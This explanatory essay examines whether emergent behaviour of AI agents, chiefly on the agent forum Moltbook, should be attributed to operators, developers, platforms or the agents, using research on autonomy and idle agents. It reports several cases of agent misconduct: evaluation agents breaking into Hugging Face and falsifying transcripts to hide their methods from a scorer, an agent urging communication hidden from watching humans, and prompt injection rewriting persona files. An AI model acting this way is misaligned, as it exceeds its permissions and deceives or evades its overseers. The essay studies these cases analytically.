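# Attributing emergent behaviour in multi-agent AI systems to human operators or to the agents

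## Agents, operators and emergent behaviour

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop that lets it take actions with tools over many steps. People now run large numbers of agents, which interact through shared code, shared documents and websites made for them. Sometimes a group of agents does something that nobody explicitly asked for, and observers disagree about whether to attribute it to the agents or to the people who set them up. The answer helps people decide what to change to prevent a repeat and whom to approach about any losses.

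The argument became widely known through Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and humans may only watch. Within days people were sharing screenshots of agents that founded religions, mused about their own consciousness and proposed talking where humans could not read their messages. Elon Musk said he saw the very early stages of the singularity. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the musings on consciousness and identity as "science fiction slop", but he also found many useful technical tips. Later analysis traced the viral posts to accounts under human influence. This does not settle whether the behaviour should be attributed to the humans or the agents, for reasons that depend on how an agent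 comes to post.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot send an email or delete a file. An agent adds software, which engineers call a harness, that turns some of the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model as new text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a loop of planning, acting and observing, and does not count a system without such a loop as an agent. The loop lets an agent try something, fail and try something else, so the person who set the task may not know which steps the agent will take.

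Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. He released it in November 2025 as a "weekend project", according to the Australian research centre ADM+S. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord, and can work with files, email, calendars and the web. It uses a separate model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models.

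OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* describes a single run. When a message arrives, the software assembles a prompt from OpenClaw's own base text, the descriptions of any installed "skills" (small packages of instructions and scripts) and certain files on the owner's machine, and sends it to the model. If the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software checks the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model, whose next output may contain another request. The run ends when the agent has delivered its final reply, when the model returns a marker meaning that it has nothing to send, or when an error, a time limit or the user stops it. The model's input therefore includes text by at least three authors: OpenClaw's programmers, whoever wrote the skills, and the owner.

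The agent often also writes some of the text that shapes its behaviour. The model carries nothing over from one session to the next, so the agent's memory consists of files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists a file of operating instructions, a persona file, a log for each day and an optional file of long-term memories. The agent writes to the memory files and reads them again later, so something it read on a forum on Monday can affect what it does on Thursday, even if no one remembers where the idea came from.

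A persona file is a text, written by the operator or edited by the agent, that sets the agent's character and interests. OpenClaw calls this file SOUL.md and loads it at every session. Its guide to the file recommends including tone, opinions, humour and a default level of bluntness. Many people presumably leave the default text unchanged, but that text also gives the agent a character. The current version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It instructs the agent to have opinions, describes each session as waking up fresh with only the files for memory, and invites the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is, provided that it tells the user. Some of the most popular threads on Moltbook were about the horror of losing one's memory, though the template's wording alone doesn't show that it caused them.

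An agent can act with nobody at the keyboard because of its heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at set intervals to run through a list of instructions. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for some kinds of Anthropic login, and describes a checklist that the owner can supply. (OpenClaw has since replaced the mechanism with ordinary scheduled jobs, as its *Heartbeat migration* explains.) The agent wakes in its main session, where it also loads its long-term memories, so its actions can draw on weeks of private work with the owner. A person switched on the timer and somebody wrote the list, even if an agent that posts at three in the morning looks spontaneous.

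### Joining Moltbook

Joining Moltbook takes the owner about a minute. According to Willison, the owner sends the agent a link to a page on the site, and the agent reads the page, downloads a few files, registers an account and returns a claim link. The owner then posts a tweet to confirm ownership. The tweet ties the account to a person, but it isn't evidence of who wrote any particular post, because a human can send the same commands to the site directly, and at launch Moltbook had no way to distinguish the two.

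The downloaded instructions also contain an entry for the agent's heartbeat list. It tells the agent to fetch another file from moltbook.com and follow its instructions if at least four hours have passed since the last visit. The heartbeat timer may therefore fire every half hour, but the agent visits the forum only every four hours. The fetching worried Willison because the agent downloads the file afresh each time, so whoever controls the website can change what thousands of agents do next without asking their owners.

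On 30 January the home page showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts, so at least nine in ten agents had never started a thread. Meta bought the site in March, and by June the site claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified human behind them.

### The parties behind an outcome

The *developer* is the organisation that trained the underlying model, and its choices can affect an agent's behaviour in unexpected ways. One Moltbook agent reported that its output went wrong whenever it tried to explain the PlayStation 2's copy protection, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to have the problem. Willison attributed this to Anthropic's content filter.

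The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up and runs an agent, and so decides its goal, instructions, tools and permissions. On Moltbook, the operator is usually a private individual. The developer and operator can be the same organisation, as in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The makers of the agent software sit between developer and operator, and their default persona file applies unless the operator replaces it.

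The *platform* is the shared environment in which agents meet. Its owner may instruct the agents directly, as Moltbook's does through its heartbeat file, but the format also influences them. Moltbook looks like Reddit, so a model trained on a lot of Reddit text may produce the kind of posts found there. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blogger's survey of the forum after its first weekend, compared it with spin-off sites for agents. On one that imitated the message board 4chan, agents adopted its quoting style without becoming especially offensive, so the setting appears to affect the style of posts more than their content.

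The operators of other agents can also influence an agent's behaviour. A man set up an agent, AI-Noon, to remind him of Islamic prayer times, and on Moltbook it began commenting on current issues in the manner of a Muslim jurist. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, picked up the concept of ikhlas, or sincerity, from AI-Noon and began to bring it into everything, though Eudaemon_0's own operator may never have heard the word.

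Outsiders with no agent of their own can also intervene. An account on Moltbook claimed to be xAI's chatbot Grok, and the real Grok account on Twitter had confirmed the claim. A person eventually admitted to arranging this with "an exploit", according to Astral Codex Ten. The blog's guess is that the exploit was little more than a tweet asking Grok to repeat the verification sentence.

### What counts as emergent

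Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one in which several agents operate and can affect what each other does or knows. Agents can do this through almost any channel, such as a direct message, a forum thread or a shared file they can edit. Once agents read each other's output, one agent's action becomes part of the next agent's prompt, and the system can behave in ways that no single agent does alone.

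For attribution, *emergent behaviour* is a group-level outcome that depends on the agents' interaction and that nobody instructed any agent to produce. Crustafarianism, the best known of Moltbook's religions, began when an agent named Memeothy declared itself the First Prophet. The first 64 agents to join also became prophets, who could add verses to a common scripture. One agent alone could not have produced this, so the religion depended on interaction, but it is less clear whether anybody instructed an agent to produce it. Memeothy's human described it as "self organizing" and said that it happened "while I slept". The blog Astral Codex Ten described most religions on the site as only about as developed as one that a human could found in four hours, and suggested that a human may have helped Crustafarianism get further.

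The interaction condition also rules out similar behaviour that agents produce independently, which is easy to mistake for a movement. If a thousand agents run the same model with the same default persona file, they may all write about the same thing without having read each other's posts. Reid and colleagues make the related point that a single flaw in an agent's specification can repeat identically across every copy. A thousand similar posts might therefore have one common cause and involve no social dynamics. The test is whether each agent would have written the same thing alone.

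Surprise is a poor guide to whether behaviour is emergent, because it depends on what the observer knew beforehand. The PlayStation episode surprised people but was not emergent, since it involved only one agent and one filter. Conversely, an emergent outcome can be predictable, like a traffic jam.

Some behaviour that looked spontaneous was scripted. Captain Clawd talked like a pirate, obviously because someone had prompted it to. The agent Shellraiser declared itself king and collected 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the site, while a cryptocurrency in its name reached a nominal value of several million dollars. Astral Codex Ten described the campaign as undoubtedly orchestrated by a human. It is hard to tell from a screenshot whether a human directed an episode like this or the agents arrived at it themselves.

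### Three questions in one

Much of the public argument over Moltbook merged three questions into a choice between two views: either humans were typing the posts and the whole thing was fake, or the agents meant what they wrote and people should worry.

- What caused the behaviour? This is *causal attribution*, a finding about which inputs made a difference to the outcome.
- Whose goal did it serve?
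- Who answers for it? This is *responsibility*, a moral or legal judgement.

A faulty brake cable can cause a crash without being accountable for it, but even careful writers conflate causation with accountability. Reid and colleagues, for example, define attribution as assigning "causal responsibility" for an outcome, which can mean either having made the difference or being accountable for the result.

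None of the three requires a view on whether agents are conscious. Astral Codex Ten proposes leaving that question to philosophers and asking instead whether a post has real causes and real effects. For example, if an agent complains about its work on a cryptocurrency site, the test is whether it is working on one and whether it complains more when the project has more bugs. For the strike that three agents called for 1 March, the test is whether any work stops that day.

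One campaign on Moltbook shows how differently the same behaviour can be attributed. The agent Eudaemon_0 posted in favour of encrypted messaging between agents, safe from "humans watching the feed", though it insisted that it did not want secrecy. The post alarmed human commentators, and it does read like the start of a conspiracy. It later emerged that Eudaemon_0's own operator had built the messaging app it favoured. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the agent was being excessively loyal more than rebellious, possibly with some "direct human puppeteering".

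It is still unclear what caused the post. The operator may have dictated it, or the agent may have drafted it unsupervised during a heartbeat because its files were full of material about the app it had been helping with. The published words would be the same in either case, so only the operator's instructions and the agent's transcripts could settle the question. It is much clearer that the post served the operator's goal, because more agents on encrypted channels meant more users for the operator's app.

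Knowing whether the operator or the agent wrote the posts does not settle who is responsible for them. The operator connected the agent to a public forum and stood to gain from the advertising, which is a fair reason to hold the operator accountable even if the agent wrote every line overnight. If another person's agent had sent private files through the app, three people would have played a part. That person had given the agent access to the files, Eudaemon_0's operator had built the app, and Moltbook's owner had invited agents with such access to read what strangers' agents wrote. The responsibility of each would depend on what they could have foreseen and prevented, and a complete record of who typed what would leave much of this undecided.

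## Separating autonomy in execution from autonomy in intent

Memeothy's human said that Crustafarianism happened "while I slept". If so, nobody was typing the posts that night, but somebody may have asked for a religion the evening before. People call the agent "autonomous" whether or not someone did, and much of the argument over attribution comes from using the word for both cases.

*Autonomy in execution* is how far an agent chooses and carries out the steps towards a goal without human involvement. *Autonomy in intent* is how far the agent, rather than a human, chose the goal for that run. A bot that spends a month promoting its owner's cryptocurrency and invents new slogans every day has a lot of autonomy in execution but almost none in intent. An assistant that thinks up its own project but needs human approval for every step has a lot of autonomy in intent but little in execution.

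### The layers of a run

In most real runs, the operators chose some things and the agents chose others, so a single verdict on the whole run will be wrong about part of it. An investigator can instead split the run into five layers and ask who chose each one.

- The final end is what the run is for, such as more members for a club.
- Sub-goals are what the agent tries to bring about on the way, such as getting a post onto a popular forum.
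- Means are the particular actions and tools, such as the wording of the post and the script that submits it.
- Limits are whatever the agent treats as off the table. They may come from a rule in its instructions, a permission it lacks or a restraint that nobody spelled out.
- Starting and stopping covers what set the run going and what would end it.

Here, saying that a party "chose" something means only that it entered the run through that party's text or settings and that nothing already in the run required it. If the owner's message reads "post about our club on Moltbook", the owner chose the forum. If the message reads "find us new members" and Moltbook first appears in the model's output, the agent chose it.

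A *given goal* is an end that a human states in the agent's instructions. A *derived goal* is one that the agent adopts in pursuing a given goal or takes over from other agents. A derived goal can be hard to distinguish from a mere means, and a reasonable check is to see what the agent does when its first attempt fails. If an agent finds a download link dead and looks for the same file elsewhere, getting the file was its goal and the link was only a means.

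An observer can easily misjudge where an agent's activity originated. *GenericAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent designed to improve itself as it works, describes an overnight session that began when the software detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gave the agent a task. It picked its own from built-in routines for patrolling the machine and improving itself, under a policy that ruled out payments, external publication and destructive changes to the system. The trigger, the limits and the general purpose were all in place before the session began. The agent chose only the particular jobs and how to do them, though this might look like initiative to the user the next morning.

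### What the published scales measure

Researchers have published several scales of autonomy, and most of their detail concerns sub-goals, means and limits.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They define five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the logs and press an emergency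 off-switch but has no other control.

"Operator" has a narrower meaning on this scale than it usually does. Someone who launches an agent and leaves it running would normally be called its operator, but here they count as an observer.

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user opens the browser and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5 the agent picks the research questions, downloads the data, runs the analysis and hands over a finished report. Control over sub-goals and means passes almost entirely to the agent, but the final goal is still the user's by definition, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. They also allow the user to be another AI agent, which raises the question of where that agent got its goal.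 The scale doesn't address this.

They separate autonomy from *agency*, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. They use "intention" broadly, for any impetus to action, and their example depends on which tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator has low agency even if it runs unsupervised all day, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. Agency in this sense is mostly about what an agent can do, so it doesn't settle who chose its goal.

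Their proposed test also cannot show whether an agent would have chosen its task, because the evaluator supplies it. The evaluator sets the task first with no help, then with approvals, then with advice and so on, until the agent passes a chosen threshold. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level.

Autonomy can be treated as a design decision separate from capability, because a developer can make a very capable model stop and ask before every action. This matters for attribution because if an agent ran for a week without asking anyone anything, a person probably decided that it should.

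*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels of autonomy used for self-driving cars. A factory arm that repeats fixed motions is at L0, a grammar checker that suggests corrections is at L1, and a robot vacuum that sometimes needs rescuing is at L2. At L3, a surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if the wound bleeds unexpectedly. At L4, a warehouse robot works continuously inside a fence, and supervisors can override it. At L5, a digital agronomist decides on planting, irrigation and harvesting, and revises its long-term strategy with no human oversight.

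In Mirsky's account, even the goals of an agent with full autonomy are sub-goals. Such an agent may generate and revise goals, which looks like autonomy in intent, but she assumes that every agent above L0 stays committed to a "persistent mission", a set of objectives it is meant to achieve. The agronomist, for example, can switch from wheat to barley but can't give up farming.

Her second scale, for disobedience, covers agents that override an instruction for the sake of the mission, as a guide dog does when it refuses to step in front of a car. At L4 an agent would break its constraints, for example if the warehouse robot crashed through the fence to carry explosives away from a fire. At L5 an agent has no instructions left to disobey, and disobedience "would mean rejecting the mission as a whole". Disobedience at this level would concern the final end, though Mirsky gives no example of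 an agent doing it.

Neither scale covers groups of agents in much detail. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) offers a taxonomy for systems in which several language-model agents divide up a job. It combines three levels of autonomy with three levels of alignment, meaning how the system is kept to its users' aims, and applies the nine combinations to twelve aspects of a system's architecture, giving 108 possible ratings. The aspects fall under four headings: how the system manages tasks, which agents it contains, how they collaborate, and how they use outside tools and data. Emergent behaviour calls for some of this detail because an operator may fix the list of agents but leave them to work out how to collaborate, and a single rating for the whole system would hide that difference.

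The systems that Händler describes still pursue "user-prompted goals". This description fits a team of coding agents working for one customer. On the forum Moltbook, each agent has its own operator and no user prompts the group as a whole, so Händler's taxonomy has no obvious place for a goal that the agents arrive at together.

In *Defining AI Agents*, a more recent survey, Lassiter and Bent (2026) sort the ways of evaluating agents under five headings. They separate autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, from goal-directed behaviour, the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. But a high score for goal-directed behaviour could reflect an agent's ability to form its own objectives or to achieve somebody else's, and these have very different implications for attribution.

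An agent could therefore reach the top of any of these autonomy scales while pursuing a goal that its owner dictated word for word. When a news report calls an agent "fully autonomous" because it worked all night, the phrase describes how the agent carried out its task.

### The dispute over whether agents can originate goals

Some writers think that the intent layer never belongs to the agent. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an author in Social Europe argued that the episode demonstrated obedience rather than agency, which the author defines as "the capacity to originate own goals". The author's test for agency is whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. By this account, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in OpenAI's evaluation were impossible to solve as instructed, yet the agents kept trying and broke into another company's systems in the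 process. The author argues that real agents would have questioned such an assignment, or broken out in order to be free.

People also carry out absurd orders, but the author argues that they have to overcome something to do so, such as their own judgement or discomfort, whereas these systems have no ends with which an order could conflict. Two details of the incident seem to count against this. Some agents ended their own runs to produce information for the rest, and a few refused to take part and called the attack unethical. The author attributes the "sacrifices" to training in coordination and to how routinely such systems start and stop copies of themselves. The author treats the refusals as statistical variation because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others.

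That last reply makes the test very hard to pass, because it takes compliance as proof that an agent has no ends of its own and dismisses refusal as noise. A fairer test would compare refusal rates over many runs. If a model refused harmful versions of a task far more often than harmless ones, its refusals would depend on the content of the request, even if it sometimes complied. The author could still answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, which is probably the better objection.

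Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Transforming Agency*, drawing on embodied theories in the philosophy of mind, which tie having a mind to being a living, acting body. They argue that an autonomous agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with the world. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. An OpenClaw agent illustrates the third condition because it depends on its heartbeat to wake it.

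They may be right, but their argument is about what kind of thing can have goals of its own. It leads to the same conclusion about every run of the same system, whether the owner dictated a religion or knew nothing about it. To tell those two runs apart, an investigator has to ask the coarser question of who chose what instead.

On that coarser question, the other side can point to three kinds of goal that an agent's operator did not set, of which derived goals are the clearest. By the Social Europe article's own account, the OpenAI agents wrongly assumed that a scorer would read how they had reached their answers and set out to falsify the transcripts, though nobody had assigned them the goal of concealment. The article treats this as a misunderstanding in the service of an assigned goal. That is compatible with saying that the agents chose concealment, because the assigned goal is in the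 top layer and concealment is in the layer below. Much of the dispute goes away once both sides say which layer they mean.

Agents can also adopt goals from their peers, as some did at OpenAI. In a controlled study, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and found that some models influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku moved its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The study measured style and stance, so it is only indirect evidence about goals. A goal adopted from a peer may still have come from a human, the operator of the agent that had it first.

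The third kind is the goal that an instruction leaves open. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent that takes in a user's prompts and feedback. The designers decided that it would have a task, but the agent chose what the task was. Whether this counts as originating a goal depends on where the task's content comes from. The obvious way to find out is to give an agent no task and watch what it does.

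### Runs with no task

The agent often does nothing useful. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten models in folders of files based on public services, such as a city's participatory budget and a hospital's staffing plan. The files contained unfinished work, including pending reviews and gaps in the records. Nothing arrived from outside during a run, so an agent's actions could not be responses to new events. Three of the prompts set no task, and the shortest of these was "Do what you want."

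In those 1,800 runs the agents nearly always read the records (96.9%), but they produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In about a third of the runs the model wrote that it needed an instruction. When explicitly asked for a summary, 86% produced something. The software gave the agents no way to ask a user questions, so in ordinary use some of the idle runs would presumably have led to a question.

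Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, found much busier agents. He ran six leading models of mid-2025 three times each, for ten cycles per run, with a memory store and a way to message the human in charge. In seven of the 18 runs the agent pursued projects, in four it experimented on itself, and in seven it philosophised about its own nature. In one of the project runs, an agent running OpenAI's o3 studied ant colonies, invented a variant of a known search algorithm, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by reading the code.

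The studies differ in their prompts as well as their models, and Szeider's prompt did give the agent some direction. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and said it must proactively choose what to explore. The software also restarted the agent whenever it finished. So a human had decided that the agent would keep going and that it would explore. The human operator's replies could also influence what the agent did. One agent running Google's Gemini asked about its purpose and learned that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent has freedom. It then chose emergence as its first topic.

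In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, alone for 30 hours each on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents climbed hills, built towers, tested the island's physics and improvised bowling. One disqualified its own juggling record after noticing that the catches had been too quick to be real, then tried again under stricter rules that it set for itself.

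Nobody had mentioned bowling or juggling, but the agents' persona file, modelled on OpenClaw's, described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Such a file doesn't name a goal, but it makes inactivity out of character. To check how much the file mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with a shorter system prompt. Among agents with the file, the choice of model still made a large difference. An AI judge scored Opus about five times as high as Haiku, a smaller Claude model, on each of four signs of play.

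### Why the same model repeats itself

The choice of model matters in all three studies. In Szeider's study, all six runs on GPT-5 and o3 turned into projects and all three on Claude Opus 4.1 turned into philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, the share of task-free runs that produced anything ranged from zero for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, although much of Apertus's output was boilerplate. Adding the public-service files only modestly changed how the models ranked by output (rank correlation 0.79, where 1 means the same order). The blogger changkun, in *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, reports an informal experiment in which Claude built Conway's Game of Life after every restart and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app.

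Training probably explains the patterns, because it determines most of a model's output when the prompt contains almost nothing. Szeider also attributes them to training. His settings may have exaggerated them, because he ran most of the models at a temperature between 0 and 0.2. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at these values the same prompt tends to produce much the same text. Low temperature can't fully explain the patterns, though, since Grok ran at 0 and varied the most, and Kozachek and Srivastava found stable differences at 0.7.

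Feedback probably adds to the effect, because a slight leaning can grow with every turn. Ko and Geiping describe the best-known case, reported by Anthropic, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other. In more than 90% of conversations, they drifted into mutual gratitude and then near-wordless "spiritual bliss". In Ko and Geiping's own debates between copies of one model, the text moved towards a region characteristic of that model, even when neither copy had a side to defend. To score how well separated these regions are, they divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by one model's own spread, and treat a value above one as separation. This score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the distance already includes both spreads, so the ratio exceeds one even for two clusters with the same centre. Selected debates also ended in comparable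 regions when repeated with different random seeds, which is more convincing evidence.

An agent on Moltbook may muse about its own identity without its owner having prompted it to, since some models seem to do this when nobody asks them for anything else.

### A trained disposition: the agent's or the developer's

Suppose Claude Opus turns to philosophy whenever it has nothing else to do. One could say that Anthropic chose this, because its training produced the tendency, every copy has it, and the company could try to train it out. One could also say that the agent chose it, because the tendency could have arisen without anyone at Anthropic wanting it. People get their dispositions from genes and upbringing, and nobody concludes from this that a pianist's parents chose her career. The comparison is limited, though, because a developer can test many copies of a model and adjust the next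 version, which parents can't do with a child.

Neither answer is enough on its own because they address different questions. Training affected the outcome, so any causal account should include both the training and the developer. But a tendency nobody intended is not a goal that a human set for that run, so under the definition above it counts towards the agent's autonomy in intent, even though the agent didn't choose its training. It makes sense to record it as a trained disposition rather than force it into either column. If a developer had deliberately trained a model to seek out new members for its forum, that would be much closer to a given goal.

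The island runs suggest what behaviour might be attributed to the agent itself when every agent has the same training and prompt. The 13 agents began with the same model, files and world, but still behaved differently. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it would review the list of what it had already built and pick a missing shape, such as an anchor, then a sailboat to go with it. It also never recorded how to jump onto platforms and never stood on one.

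Agent 12's first direction was presumably chance, and its notes then turned that direction into a lasting project. Notes like these affect behaviour. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one building technique from another agent's memory, that agent went from six towers to two on average, with no change on three other tasks. The Social Europe author might call agent 12's project statistical variation too. But neither the developer nor the experimenters chose it, and the agent's own writing carried it from session to session. If any goal in these studies originated with an agent, it is probably one like this.

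### An agent that founds a mock religion

In an invented case, a woman who runs an online group for home bakers tells her agent to "grow our community" and goes to bed. By morning the agent has founded the Church of the Eternal Sourdough on an agent forum, and 40 agents have joined. The church has a creed and a link to the baking group, and every agent that joins becomes a deacon.

| Layer | What happened | Who chose it | What could change the answer |
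|---|---|---|---|
| Final end | A bigger baking group | Operator | An earlier message asking for a church for its own sake |
| Sub-goals | Found a church, recruit deacons | Agent | The same idea in the persona file, or in a thread the agent had just read |
| Means | A creed, posts, a sign-up page | Agent | Draft verses among the operator's files |
| Limits | No use of her email account; a note that the church is a joke | Operator for the email; unclear for the note | A rule about honesty in the agent software's base text |
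| Starting and stopping | A heartbeat at 2 a.m.; no end point | Operator, who left the timer on | A command that she sent during the night |

The top row simplifies the case. Her instruction left open what "grow" and "community" meant, and the agent decided both, so it partly determined even the final goal. She presumably wanted more bakers, but the agent counted other agents. It also had no reason to stop, since a community can always be bigger.

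The church is a derived goal, but the agent may not have thought of it unaided. If its log shows that it had read about Crustafarianism an hour earlier, the idea came partly from a peer, and perhaps from that peer's owner. If a dozen agents on the same model start churches when asked to grow a baking group, a trained disposition is the better explanation. If the persona file mentions a love of absurd theology, the woman who wrote the file deserves more of the credit for the idea.

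On Feng and colleagues' scale, she was an observer that night, or an approver if the agent would have woken her to ask for a password. On Mirsky's scale, the agent would be at about L4, because she could have overridden it. If her message had instead been "found a sourdough religion and get agents to join", both ratings would be the same, even though the idea would then have been entirely hers.

The agent's response to a new instruction the next day would be more informative than what it did overnight. Suppose the operator finds the church embarrassing and tells the agent to share recipes instead. If it drops the church, the religion was only a way of doing what she had asked. If it keeps ordaining deacons at every heartbeat because its memory file now describes it as head of the church, the goal it derived from her original instruction has persisted after she replaced that instruction. It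 would then be fair to say that the agent is pursuing a goal of its own, even though she could still stop it by deleting a few lines of text.

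## Listing what humans put into the system

Whether to attribute the sourdough church to the agent or to people depends on what else the agent had been given. An investigator who doesn't check will tend to credit the agent with anything left unexplained. It helps to first list everything that people put into the system: training, system prompt, persona file, platform instructions, tools and permissions, seeded content, live prompts, and the selection of which outputs were shown. Each entry should include who controlled the input, which version was in use at the time, and what record it left.

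In *When Agents Talk*, a study of malicious posts on Moltbook, 10a Labs (2026) gives a shorter list. It traces an agent's behaviour to "human-written configuration files", chiefly SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, and concludes that the people who create agents determine what the agents believe and which topics they take up. 10a Labs calls this "delegated agency". The software carries out human instructions, but other agents and the platform's ranking system also affect what happens, so the outcome may not be under any one person's control.

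This is a reasonable starting point, but it treats these files as having one author, when the software's makers, the platform and the agent all write parts of them. An owner may never have read any of them.

### The eight inputs

The developer controls training, and identifying it requires the exact model name and version, which are often hard to find. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), a University of Passau study of Moltbook, found that only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profile. People also overlook training because many agents share it, so a habit of the model can look like the culture of the forum. Running agents without a task, as Szeider did, shows what the model does by default.

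The makers of the agent software control most of the system prompt. OpenClaw's code is public, but the model doesn't always receive the workspace files exactly as written. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw by default cuts off any workspace file after 20,000 characters, and it adds the heartbeat list to the prompt on every turn, even when the owner is discussing something else. A rule near the end of a long file may never reach the model, and a checklist meant for the forum may influence a private conversation. The best record of what the model received is a copy of the whole assembled prompt.

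The owner controls the persona file but often doesn't write it deliberately. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a set-up step called "hatching", in which a new agent asks the user prepared questions about its name, its response style and how to address its operator. Someone who spent two minutes answering them might sincerely report having given the agent no instructions. Outsiders see only the resulting behaviour and can easily mistake it for the agent's own character. The persona file that Cloos and colleagues gave their island agents included the line "Swearing is allowed when it lands", so well-timed swearing from one of them would have been weak evidence that it had a personality of its own.

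Persona files can also change. *Autoreflection* (2026), which uses OpenClaw as its main example, describes one route, prompt injection, in which a stranger's text steers an agent with write access into editing its own file. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a similar system, names the user, other agents and automated processes as possible editors, and reports no mechanism for detecting the resulting drift. The file on the owner's machine today may differ from the one the agent used in February, so an investigator needs a dated copy.

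The site's owner controls the platform instructions. Earlier versions may be publicly available in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Operators overlook these instructions because they didn't write them and don't keep them on their own machines.

Tools and permissions come from the owner, the platform and whoever wrote the installed skills. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that the scripts in a skill can run directly on the owner's machine without the model inspecting them, so the model may never have chosen an action taken under the agent's name. The main records are the list of installed skills and the log of tool calls. Missing permissions belong in the inventory too, since an agent that can't send private messages can recruit only in public.

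Seeded content is text or data that someone leaves where an agent will read it, such as a folder of notes or a planted forum post. It is easy to miss because the agent appears to have found it unaided. The owner may have left it there by accident. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated check on Moltbook posts, and it flagged 34.6% of agents for revealing personal information about their owners, such as their occupation or health, that was not in the agent's public profile. Few owners can have asked their agents to reveal this. File dates help show what was available to an agent, but a log of what it opened is better.

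Live prompts are the messages that reach an agent during a run, including those that a timer sends. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) used a timer to wake each of their Moltbook agents for about 400 sessions in a week. Some agents received the message "Check your Moltbook heartbeat and engage per your SOUL.md personality." A person wrote that message, and it directs the agent to its persona every time. The owner usually holds the transcripts, but if a human posts through the site's programming interface, there may be no transcript because no agent took part.

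Finally, people select which outputs others see when they take screenshots or set a study's filter. Those outputs can be compared with the full archive. 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts but sorted only 4,943 of them into topics, nearly all of those with more than 50 comments. It suggests that agents are "disproportionately drawn to questions of their own existence", but its sample is the 2% of posts that drew the most discussion. By the Passau count, 59.6% of Moltbook posts received no comments.

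### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

The platform's instructions can matter more to a forum-wide outcome than anything an individual owner writes. An owner's persona file affects one agent, while Moltbook's heartbeat file affects every agent that fetches it.

To measure this, Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, from 27 January to 9 March 2026, along with 41 archived copies of the site's three instruction files. *heartbeat.md* is the checklist for each visit, *skill.md* is a reference document on using the site, and *rules.md* sets limits. The researchers identified six changes by comparing successive copies, then compared activity in the seven days before and after each change. They had only four days of data after the last one.

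| Date | Change | Activity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limits on commenting, including 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.91 to 3.96 (down 88%) |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 (down 83%) |
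| 25 February | Maths puzzles to verify posts; looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 (up 160%) |
| About 1 March | Redesigned heartbeat checklist | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 (down 48%) |

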